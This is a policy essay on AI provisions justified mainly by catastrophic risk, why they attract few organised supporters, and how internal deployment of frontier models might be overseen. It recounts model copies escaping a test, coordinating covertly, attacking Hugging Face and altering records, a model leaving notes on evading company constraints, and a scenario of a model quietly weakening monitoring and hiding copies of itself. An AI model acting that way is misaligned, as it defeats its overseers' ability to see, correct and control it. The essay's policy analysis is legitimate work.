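# AI provisions that only catastrophic-risk concerns justify, and how they might win support

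## What makes an AI provision catastrophe-specific

An AI provision is catastrophe-specific if there would be no good case for it without considering catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass deaths, damage on a comparable scale or a permanent loss of human control. A shared measure is one that people concerned about catastrophic risk support and at least one other group wants for its own reasons. For example, a duty to report accidents can protect customers, warn security agencies of an attack and, at the extreme, help avert a disaster, so groups that agree on little else can all support it.

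The distinction began to matter in practice in the United States in 2026. According to the Washington think tank IFP, in July copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House version would halt all training of advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The same month Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban AI that improves itself, citing the possible extinction of civilisation, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

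### Terms

Laws set numerical thresholds for catastrophe that are lower than the word suggests. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same thresholds. The term therefore has to cover both an event as deadly as a bad hotel fire and a permanent loss of human control, which has no precedent.

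A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under SB 53, the term covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, according to a comparison of these laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

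Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. OpenAI's agents acted outside human direction for a time in July, but the larger fear is that nobody could regain control of such systems. Scheming is a narrower term for an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. SB 53 does not use the term, but its list of reportable incidents includes a similar case, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke that behaviour.

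The last term, constituency, means an organised group that will use money, votes or political credit to support a measure. People who only tell pollsters that they approve of the measure are not yet a constituency. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November midterm elections, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He still doubts that Congress has the votes to override a presidential veto of rules strong enough to slow the race between AI companies.

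### The removal test

The removal test is whether anyone would still have reason to press for a provision if its supporters withdrew the catastrophic-risk argument for it. The test counts only reasons that people actually hold, which excludes a rationale that safety advocates made up to win votes, since they would drop it if they lost interest in the measure. Whittlestone makes the same distinction in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, where she urges advocates to look for policies that "genuinely" serve other goals and warns against false pretences.

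Ordinary harms easily justify incident reporting, which requires a developer to tell a public body within a fixed time when something has gone seriously wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent; New York and Illinois shorten the normal period to 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and industry frameworks, notes that 72 hours is also a familiar deadline for reporting data breaches and cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Lawmakers were borrowing a tool that regulators already used for ordinary harms. The European code of practice goes further in covering such harms, with deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for the death of one person, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

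Most of that list would remain if catastrophe were removed from it. Consumer groups have a stake in reports of injury, and security agencies have one in reports of breaches. Insurers need a record of past losses to price AI liability, and they would need it badly under Khanna's bill, which Stan reports would require extensive liability cover before release.

Even so, one part of incident reporting would, as written, be of no use to someone who gave no weight to catastrophic risk. SB 53's clause on deceptive models covers behaviour that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if it causes no injury or damage. Reporting laws can also miss incidents of wide public interest. IFP judges that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

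One possible provision is a legal limit on how much companies may automate AI research, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, explained the concern in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told senators that AI systems already write almost all the code at the leading companies, where humans are now something like managers of AI employees. If research were fully automated, he said, humans would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, dependent on the staff's own explanations of what was going on while everything moved faster. In response, Khanna proposes banning models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

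Without the catastrophic argument, two other arguments for that ban remain. The first is that a company could concentrate power by keeping its best systems for itself and pulling far ahead of everyone else, a risk that IFP lists but calls speculative. The second is public benefit. In *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Townhall, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes that each frontier developer pledge at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serving users, so that AI is used to cure diseases rather than to build the next AI systems. He cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40 per cent that way.

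Thayer's pledge would be voluntary, and it would cap the share of computing power that a company puts into everything other than serving users, without limiting any particular activity. A company now at 60 per cent would drop to 25 per cent. Once its total computing power had grown to 2.4 times its current level, that 25 per cent would be as large as the old 60 per cent, and the company could spend all of it on automated research. The argument from cures also counts against limiting automated research, which might itself bring the cures sooner. Thayer's case therefore supports a measure much weaker than a ban, and he also relies on the danger of self-improvement to make it.

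IFP's selection of policies points to the same result. One of its criteria for near-term measures is that they impose low costs or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely, which is close to the removal test. Twenty-three recommendations meet its criteria, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, export controls and more money for the government's AI testing centre. None is a binding limit on automated research. IFP wants officials to draft guidelines and risk thresholds in advance, but it does not argue that the present state of automation justifies putting them into effect.

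### Three grades

The test therefore gives a grade more often than a yes or no.

Some provisions cover only catastrophic risk and so have no other rationale. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

For other provisions, such as the limit on automated research, reasons besides catastrophic risk support only a weaker version. These cases are the most likely to mislead, because a politician who favours redirecting computing power towards medicine can sound like a supporter of the full limit.

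Finally, a rationale other than catastrophic risk may support the full provision. This is the case for requirements to report actual harm and for rules that make developers guard their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, and he says that nobody in Congress likes this. A legislator who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can vote for strict security solely to prevent such theft.

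How catastrophe-specific a provision is depends on its wording. The power to shut down an AI system, for example, can be drafted broadly or narrowly. The Sanders–Casar bill, as Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes it, would let a federal department order potentially dangerous systems off the internet, or have them modified or disabled. That resembles a consumer regulator's power to recall faulty products. Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, has drafted a much narrower power. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays a report by Politico, the government could block a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's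 control. That wording spares industry a good deal of interference, but it also gives people with smaller or different complaints no reason to care whether the bill passes.

Some philosophers would object to classifying provisions as catastrophe-specific. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against any sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks. That seems right at the statutory thresholds, because an AI-run cyberattack that costs $1.1 billion is the same sort of event as one that costs $900 million, and the same people want to prevent both. The objection is weaker for more severe outcomes. A permanent loss of human control has no everyday version for a consumer agency to police, and the provisions aimed at preventing it depend most on the argument from catastrophic risk.

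### Reasons and supporters

Discussions of these provisions often confuse the claim that only catastrophic risk justifies a provision with the claim that only groups concerned about that risk support it. Other organised groups can support a provision even if catastrophic risk is its only justification.

The coalition for limits on automated AI research has grown without gaining a new argument. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, then urged Congress to act decisively. The Center is an established progressive think tank that usually works on the economy, health care and elections, so its support broadened the coalition. But its reason was the potential threat to the world from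 automated AI research, the same reason safety organisations already gave.

A security agency that fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus fears mass death, which is a catastrophic risk by definition. The agency may be a powerful new supporter of a licence or a test, but it does not add a justification beyond catastrophic risk.

A good reason unrelated to catastrophic risk does not guarantee that anyone will defend a provision. Whistleblower protection helps against many kinds of wrongdoing, and CSIS describes it as widely accepted, effective and cheap. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included it, but legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill.

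Nor does a single justification doom one. California enacted its quarterly risk summaries without a second rationale, presumably because they ask little of companies. CSIS finds that the modest state bills, which mirror what industry already does, became law while the heaviest ones failed. Still, a coalition that rests on one argument is exposed to anyone who rejects it. President Trump has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, and that dismissal, if Congress or the public accepts it, counts against every supporter of a ban on self-improving AI at once. It does much less damage to a rule on reporting injuries. (The political reasons why so few groups take up these provisions are a further matter.)

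### The five provisions

Five proposals depend most heavily on the catastrophic argument:

- Oversight of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, would prevent a developer from running a dangerous model for months without any outsider knowing.
- Tests for loss of control and scheming would prevent companies from relying on a model that only appears to accept human direction.
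- Limits on automated AI research would prevent AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check the work.
- Compute-triggered licences, permissions that the law would require before anyone trains or releases a model above a set amount of computing, would prevent a company from creating such a model before a regulator has judged its safeguards.
- The capacity to pause, meaning the legal powers, technical means and monitoring needed to halt AI development and confirm that it has halted, would prevent a government from deciding to stop and finding that it cannot.

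Much of what these provisions govern happens before a product reaches a customer, the stage at which existing law is weakest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this weakness to product regulation, where duties begin when a company puts something on the market and outsiders can see the results. SB 53 covers some activity inside the company through its risk summaries, but its definition of "deploy" still covers only making a model available to a third party.

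One question is how much protection against catastrophe depends on these five provisions, since shared measures also provide some. IFP would start with preparatory steps that are worth having in any case. Wiblin, by contrast, regards slowing the race while models are around the human level as the minimum, and thinks disaster is more likely than not without it. Another question is how the provisions could win support. Whittlestone sketches three routes: persuading officials and the public that the risk is real, finding policies that truly serve other goals as well, or having blueprints ready for when an incident changes opinion.

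## Why these provisions attract few organised supporters

Large groups with a common interest often do nothing to advance it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and his explanation fits much of what has happened to the five provisions.

### Olson's sum

Protection from catastrophe is a public good. If a law provides it, nobody can exclude the people who did nothing to get the law passed, so each person has a reason to let others do the work.

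Suppose n people would share equally in a total gain of V from a law, and a contribution costing c raises the law's chance of passing by p. The contribution is worthwhile for the group if pV is greater than c, but because the contributor gets only 1/n of the gain, it is worthwhile for them only if pV/n is greater than c.

For example, a law worth $100 billion to 330 million Americans is worth about $300 to each of them. If a $100 donation raises the chance of passage by one in ten million, the public gains $10,000 in expectation, but the donor gains only three thousandths of a cent. A company that stands to lose $5 billion from the same law can profit from lobbying against it even if nobody else helps. If $25 million of lobbying lowers the chance of passage by one percentage point, the company saves $50 million in expectation.

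Each person has a large stake in preventing a catastrophe, because it includes their own life, although accounts of Olson usually say that members of a large group have only small stakes. Even so, the large stake gives them little personal reason to donate, because one donation changes so little. Suppose the law cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, and count a life at $10 million, which is roughly what American regulators do. The law is then worth $100,000 to each person. If a $100 donation raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million, the donor's own expected return is one cent.

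This calculation leaves out the many people who give to causes out of conscience, so it explains why such groups stay small better than why they exist at all. Olson also described exceptions. Small groups organise easily because each member's share of the benefit is large. Large groups can organise if they offer something that only members get, such as cheap insurance, or if they can compel people to pay, as some unions can. One member with a big enough stake may also pay for everything.

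### Wilson's table

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: unions and employers fight over labour law | Client politics: farmers win a subsidy that taxpayers barely notice |
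| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers resist a safety law that would protect every driver | Majoritarian politics: most people pay for state pensions and most people draw them |

The bottom left cell is called entrepreneurial because the beneficiaries have not organised, so a legislator, journalist or campaigner has to take up their cause. A policy can change cells when perceptions change, because Wilson meant costs and benefits as people perceive them.

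All five provisions start in that cell. Their costs fall first on a few rich companies, while their benefits go to everyone alive and to people not yet born, who cannot organise in support. The benefit is also invisible when a provision works. A mayor who builds a flood wall can point to it after the next storm, but a legislator whose law prevents an AI system from escaping its developer's control has no visible event to point to.

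Oversight of internal deployment is the clearest example of a provision with few organised supporters. Developers would lose some secrecy and staff time and face delays, while the public never uses the systems concerned and so has no complaint about them. Tests for loss of control and scheming are similar, except that the organisations that run them would get more work and so have a concentrated interest in the rule, though they are a tiny lobby.

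A compute-triggered licence could move to another cell. It would burden the companies above the threshold, but it might also protect them from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. If the established companies came to see it that way, they would become powerful supporters of the licence and would want it written in their favour.

Limits on automated AI research and the capacity to pause face a different difficulty, because developers would not be the only ones harmed. Cures for diseases might come later, and a long pause would also hurt chipmakers, data centre builders, investors and ordinary users. The companies could then oppose a pause on the public's behalf as well as their own, which makes it the hardest of the five provisions to win.

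### Who asks for them

The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, reports that an exact-word search found "cyber" in 518 of them, about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". The essay originally concluded that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its control of its future.

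An exact-word search misses submissions that describe the danger in other words, as one reader objected. The reader had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, check every submission for loss of control or similar concerns, and it found 108, or 7 per cent. The essay's author accepted that figure for the broader concept. He then used an AI model to recheck 64 submissions tagged as concerned with AI pursuing its own goals, and counted about nine that mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or similar outcomes. So 7 per cent is the better figure for loss of control, and the original "under 1 per cent" holds only for the most extreme outcomes. Both recounts relied on a language model's reading of the submissions.

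Some other participants actively wanted less attention to extreme risks. CCG and GNI (2026), two groups that work on digital rights, asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat" and put human accountability and legal liability first. The official summary had a similar emphasis. Its recurring themes included global AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

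Olson's theory does not explain this result very well, because the groups that wrote to the UN had already organised and made the effort to take part. They asked for what their members, funders and missions required, which for most of them did not include measures against loss of control. Supporters are therefore scarce both because few new groups form around catastrophic risk and because existing groups have other work to do or do not believe in the risk.

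Some groups that worry about catastrophic risks also avoid mentioning them to officials. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. They named no specific risk because they feared that officials would otherwise dismiss the whole letter. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. Counts of submissions therefore understate private concern, but officials who read the submissions cannot see that concern either.

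The essay estimates that AI safety governance has roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people worldwide. By the end of 2025, the UN's climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers. The comparison is loose, as the author concedes, because the climate observers include industry associations and the environmental movement has had half a century to grow. But even if only one in ten of those observers were a campaigning group, there would be more than eight for each AI organisation. American AI governance also has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author, who argues for more advocacy, discloses that he runs an organisation that does it.

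### Access to officials

Companies have much better access to officials. The same essay cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics one.

Those figures cover a year of hard bargaining over the European Union's AI Act. "Civil society" includes consumer and rights groups, so safety organisations had at most some of the 12 meetings. Although industry had seven times as many meetings as civil society, the Act still passed with duties on the largest models.

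In the United States a handful of people may have come closer to one. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering an executive order on government access to new AI models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) relays a New York Times report that one option would have put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director's office and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews. These reviews would not necessarily have stopped a model's release.

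The order President Trump signed in June asks developers to give the government voluntary access for up to 30 days before wider release. *Free to Build* (2026), a newsletter article on the order, says an earlier draft reportedly contained a 90-day review window, and that the White House shelved that draft in May after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both men control companies that build frontier models.

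This report is second-hand and shows only that the change followed the lobbying. Officials may have had their own doubts about 90 days, a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. Still, the episode closely matches Olson's account. Two people with billions at stake had reason to intervene and the means to reach the White House, while most of the people a longer review would have protected did not know a draft existed.

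The draft also shows how such a proposal can start without a mass movement. *Free to Build* attributes the administration's change of position partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Security officials had a concentrated interest in that ability. They had less reason to care how developers use AI internally to build the next model, and the order places no binding limits on development.

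### Money in the midterms

The theory explains election spending in 2026 less well. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal campaign records for two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its main backers are OpenAI's president and several investors. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Together the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and lost his primary in the state.

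Opponents of regulation seem to have spent less than its supporters, though on Olson's account they should have spent more. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First, which supports regulation, put its own total at more than $63 million, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future, which opposes it. Wealthy donors who give out of conviction, and a company that wants rules for its own industry, can evidently substitute for a large membership, which is close to Olson's case of the member who pays for everything.

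But funding for stricter regulation does not necessarily support the five provisions. Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's top beneficiaries, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand transparency and technical standards. Representative Celeste Maloy, whom the group also backed, has a bill on evaluating AI for nuclear-related risks. Scott Wiener, elected to the House with the group's help, comes closest to the five provisions because he wrote California's SB 53, which requires summaries of risk from internal use. None of these measures amounts to a licence or a pause. NDTV Profit also describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

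Win-loss records are weak evidence of influence. Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. But Leading the Future favoured safe seats, where its candidates would usually have won anyway. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending before the general election went to contested general-election races.

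Donors to politicians in safe seats get access, which is most useful for blocking bills. A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes, and then avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it by winning at any one of these stages. But a donation does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

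### Approval and priority

Voters do care about AI. Besides the large majority that Wiblin reports for keeping AI safety rules, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI will harm society more than it helps. But both questions mentioned AI, so they don't measure salience, the importance that voters give an issue when it competes with others. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

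Policies on a narrower subject can be both popular and important to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one in their own community. NDTV Profit reports that on the day of the midterms, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre construction.

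Data centres are a useful comparison because they involve the same technology and electorate. People who live near a data centre can see it and worry about its effects on their environment and resources, and they can vote on it in a local election where a few hundred people may decide the result. Olson and Wilson would both expect these residents to organise, and they have. But they usually want a building permit refused, and a test for scheming would not help them achieve that.

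In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht concluded that safety measures poll well but are "no vote winner yet". He argued that a proposal without voters behind it can still pass if a major party adopts it or if both parties quietly agree to it. Quiet agreement works only for measures that impose small burdens, because a large burden gives somebody a reason to start a public fight. On this argument, a modest reporting duty might pass quietly, but a power to halt AI development almost certainly would not.

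His doubt that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 is out of date, since by September several were proposing bans. In his victory speech, Georgia's Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, attacked executives who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. But Common Dreams reports that in late September the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, said he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", and Trump said the companies would police one another. For now, a party platform may draw attention to the provisions more easily than it gets them passed, because each party has a reason to oppose measures associated with the other.

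### When diffuse interests have won

Concentrated interests do not always prevail, as the United States' car safety law and Clean Air Act show. The lawyer Ralph Nader, the model of Wilson's entrepreneur, attacked the car industry in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. The scandal brought Nader public attention he might not otherwise have had, and Congress passed a national safety law within months.

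Air pollution had millions of victims who could see and smell it. Around 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely challenger to President Nixon, competed with him to appear tougher on pollution, and the Clean Air Act became law that December. The Act let private citizens sue to enforce it, and foundations paid for permanent environmental law groups that were still working long after the demonstrations ended.

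AI safety now has some of the same advantages. It has entrepreneurs in Congress and rich backers, and its opponents have also blundered. The industry's prominent role in defeating Bores mobilised safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit, and employees' anger led OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to cancel a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future. Unlike smog, however, a developer's failure to test for scheming has no effect that people notice in their daily lives. An accident could change that for a time, but supporters can't control when one happens.

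The ozone treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because governments acted while most of the harm was still a forecast. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The victims would be future skin cancer patients all over the world, a very diffuse group. Yet governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause of the ozone hole discovered over Antarctica two years earlier.

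A split in the opposition helped. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came out for international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. Anthropic's support for some regulation marks a similar split in the AI industry, but Anthropic has no substitute for frontier models to sell. It can gain from rules that hold its rivals to standards it already meets. It would gain much less from a pause that stopped its own work, unless it believed both that the danger was real and that its competitors would stop too.

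## Oversight of AI used inside the companies that build it

A rule that applies when a company releases an AI model doesn't cover the model before release. Developers use new models internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect that some of the most capable models will never be released. Oversight of internal deployment would give an outside body information about such models, and perhaps some power over them, while only the developer is using them.

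### Why release is the wrong trigger

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a model used inside the company usually has fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but for research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to run code on company servers, change experimental code or start a training run, none of which a public chatbot can do.

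Employees also have closer access to the model than customers, who reach it through an interface that limits and logs what they do. Some employees can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request. One of them could make the model act harmfully, either deliberately or by accident through a badly written prompt. Other AI systems may also use the model, with one model deciding which others to call on.

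The third difference is the work that internal models do. They design experiments and write code for the next generation of models. A company could also have one study its users' private behaviour, with access to data that no customer would get.

Outsiders can see very little of how AI companies use their own models internally. A public model soon attracts complaints, research papers and press coverage, and a regulator can try it. When only employees use a model, outsiders lack these sources of information. There is also no obvious time for an inspection, because an experiment can become a tool that the company relies on without anyone deciding to deploy it. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further on the company's own code and connecting it to new tools. By March the assessment may be badly out of date, even though no single change was large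 enough to require a new one.

Commercial pressure is weaker as well. A company that sells an unreliable model loses customers and reputation, so it has a reason to fix the model before release. Stix and colleagues point out that it has less reason to fix a model that only its own staff will use.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models taking the test had none of the usual guardrails, and one was more capable than any model OpenAI had released. They broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which had not consented. Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, later investigated and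 found that about 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on their own, had set up a hidden forum and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 joined the attack, and some tried to hide it by altering the records.

The day before it announced the attack, OpenAI disclosed a separate case in which an unreleased model had posted its benchmark results publicly after being told to keep them private. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and resumed using it internally. No law required the withdrawal, which counts in favour of leaving such decisions to companies. But by Transformer's estimate, the public heard about the case at least ten weeks late, and two months after OpenAI had celebrated the model's mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour.

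The Hugging Face attack shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It is weaker evidence about a lasting loss of control, because the agents were taking a hacking test and OpenAI regained control of them. Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist quoted by Infobae, said that researchers already knew models took shortcuts, but that the scale was new. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist quoted in the same article, was more disturbed by the deliberate deception. His concern seems right, since a developer's oversight of its own models depends on records that the models have not altered.

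### Two threats in Apollo's primer

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two ways in which unsupervised internal use could end very badly.

The first is loss of control through automated research. In this scenario, a company gives a capable model the broad task of improving its AI research. The model does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it harder problems, more computing power and less supervision. It then meets obstacles, such as slow ethics reviews and staff who keep trying to change its goals. Sometimes it quietly works around one and succeeds, and because training reinforces whatever succeeds, it learns to do this regularly. In time it routinely seeks resources and freedom from interference. It might hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or shape its successors to share its aims. By the time anyone noticed, the company might have millions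 of copies running throughout its systems.

Speed would make this harder to catch. The primer starts from an estimate that better algorithms let developers get the same performance each year with a third of the computing power. Efficiency after t years is then

E(t) = E₀ × 3^t

If AI help raises the yearly factor from 3 to 9, a year of progress at the old pace takes half a year, because 9 is 3 squared. This doubles the speed of progress, though Stix and colleagues call it a tripling. Tripling the speed would raise the yearly factor to 27 and fit a year's progress into four months. Human reviewers would have half as much time to check each new model if the speed doubled, and a third as much if it tripled.

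The scenario depends on a chain of conditions, and when the primer appeared there was no public evidence about what developers allowed their internal models to do. Some evidence has since emerged. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. Those notes closely resemble the behaviour Apollo described. The scenario also requires a model to pursue its own aim for months while gathering resources, which the notes do not show.

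The second threat is a concentration of power, which could happen even if the AI is obedient. A chief executive, a small group or a whole company could use an internal model to pull far ahead of everyone else and gain economic or political power that nobody outside could see or check. The primer warns that this could damage democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. A company might restrict its best model to a few senior people for good security reasons, but that would also leave fewer witnesses to any abuse.

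Stix and colleagues give a small example of how an insider can steer a model. The system prompt of Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok was a public product and the instruction came to light, but a similar instruction in a model that only employees used might never be discovered.

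Power could become dangerously concentrated only if one company gained a large, lasting lead. Rivals have tended to catch up within months, which is evidence against such a lead. But outsiders can measure only the gap between released models, and the worry is about a gap between unreleased ones.

### What oversight would involve

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers about the capabilities of their internal models, the uses they make of them, the safeguards and the company's own rules. Four questions come first because the answers would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the company:

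- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models differ in ability from its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question also touches on AI's role in building new models, which raises issues of its own.

Most definitions of an internal model cover only models that are available exclusively inside the company. If a law used such a definition, a developer could escape the rules by selling access to a few clients. Charnock and colleagues instead include any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or the upkeep of key systems, even if customers can also use it.

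The public would get a general summary, while regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easy to enforce, but a model's abilities could jump between reports. Reports triggered by change are more informative, but they rely on the developer to notice the change and admit that it is significant. A change could count as significant if it undermines the developer's last safety case, its argument that the model is safe enough to use.

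*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests other triggers for a closer review: test results that show sophisticated deception, the use of a model for a new kind of high-stakes task, or a pattern of incidents. A regulator could also set a limit on the computing power that a company uses to run a model internally. Such a limit would be harder to evade than a judgement about risk, though it might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

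The reviewer then has to check whether the reports are true. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That is optimistic for a confidential report that hardly anyone reads. Direct access to the models is a better check, and it is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR examine their most capable internal models, though they did so voluntarily and could stop.

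The proposals are weakest on what a reviewer could order. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists fines scaled to revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, and a ban on releasing models until the company's internal use complies with the rules. A release ban would not deter a company that mainly wanted to use the model itself. Stix and colleagues leave the decisions to the company, with an internal team monitoring the models and an internal board deciding on their use. The government might offer energy supplies and security in return for information. A stronger regulator could order a developer to withdraw a model's permission to start training runs, or to stop using the model until someone had repeated a test. American nuclear regulation is already closer to this, with government inspectors stationed at the plants.

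### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have rules that touch on internal use.

| Law | Duties on internal use | Who checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish an approach to catastrophic risk from internal use; review safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company; send summaries of risk, normally every quarter | Office of Emergency Services | No minimum standard of safety |
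| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly identical, plus registration with the state every two years | Department of Financial Services, which can issue more detailed rules | Not in force until 2027; covers only models with a link to New York |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Has provisions on internal use, which Transformer also judges undemanding | Outside auditors, from January 2028 | Auditors ask whether a developer follows its safety plan, not whether the plan is any good |
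| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess risks throughout a model's life; report serious incidents even before release | The European Commission's AI Office | Full reports on a model fall due only when it goes on the market |

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A developer could argue that a model running thousands of experiments a day is still under development, and no court has rejected that argument. Both states also let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Officials will at least be able to see from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

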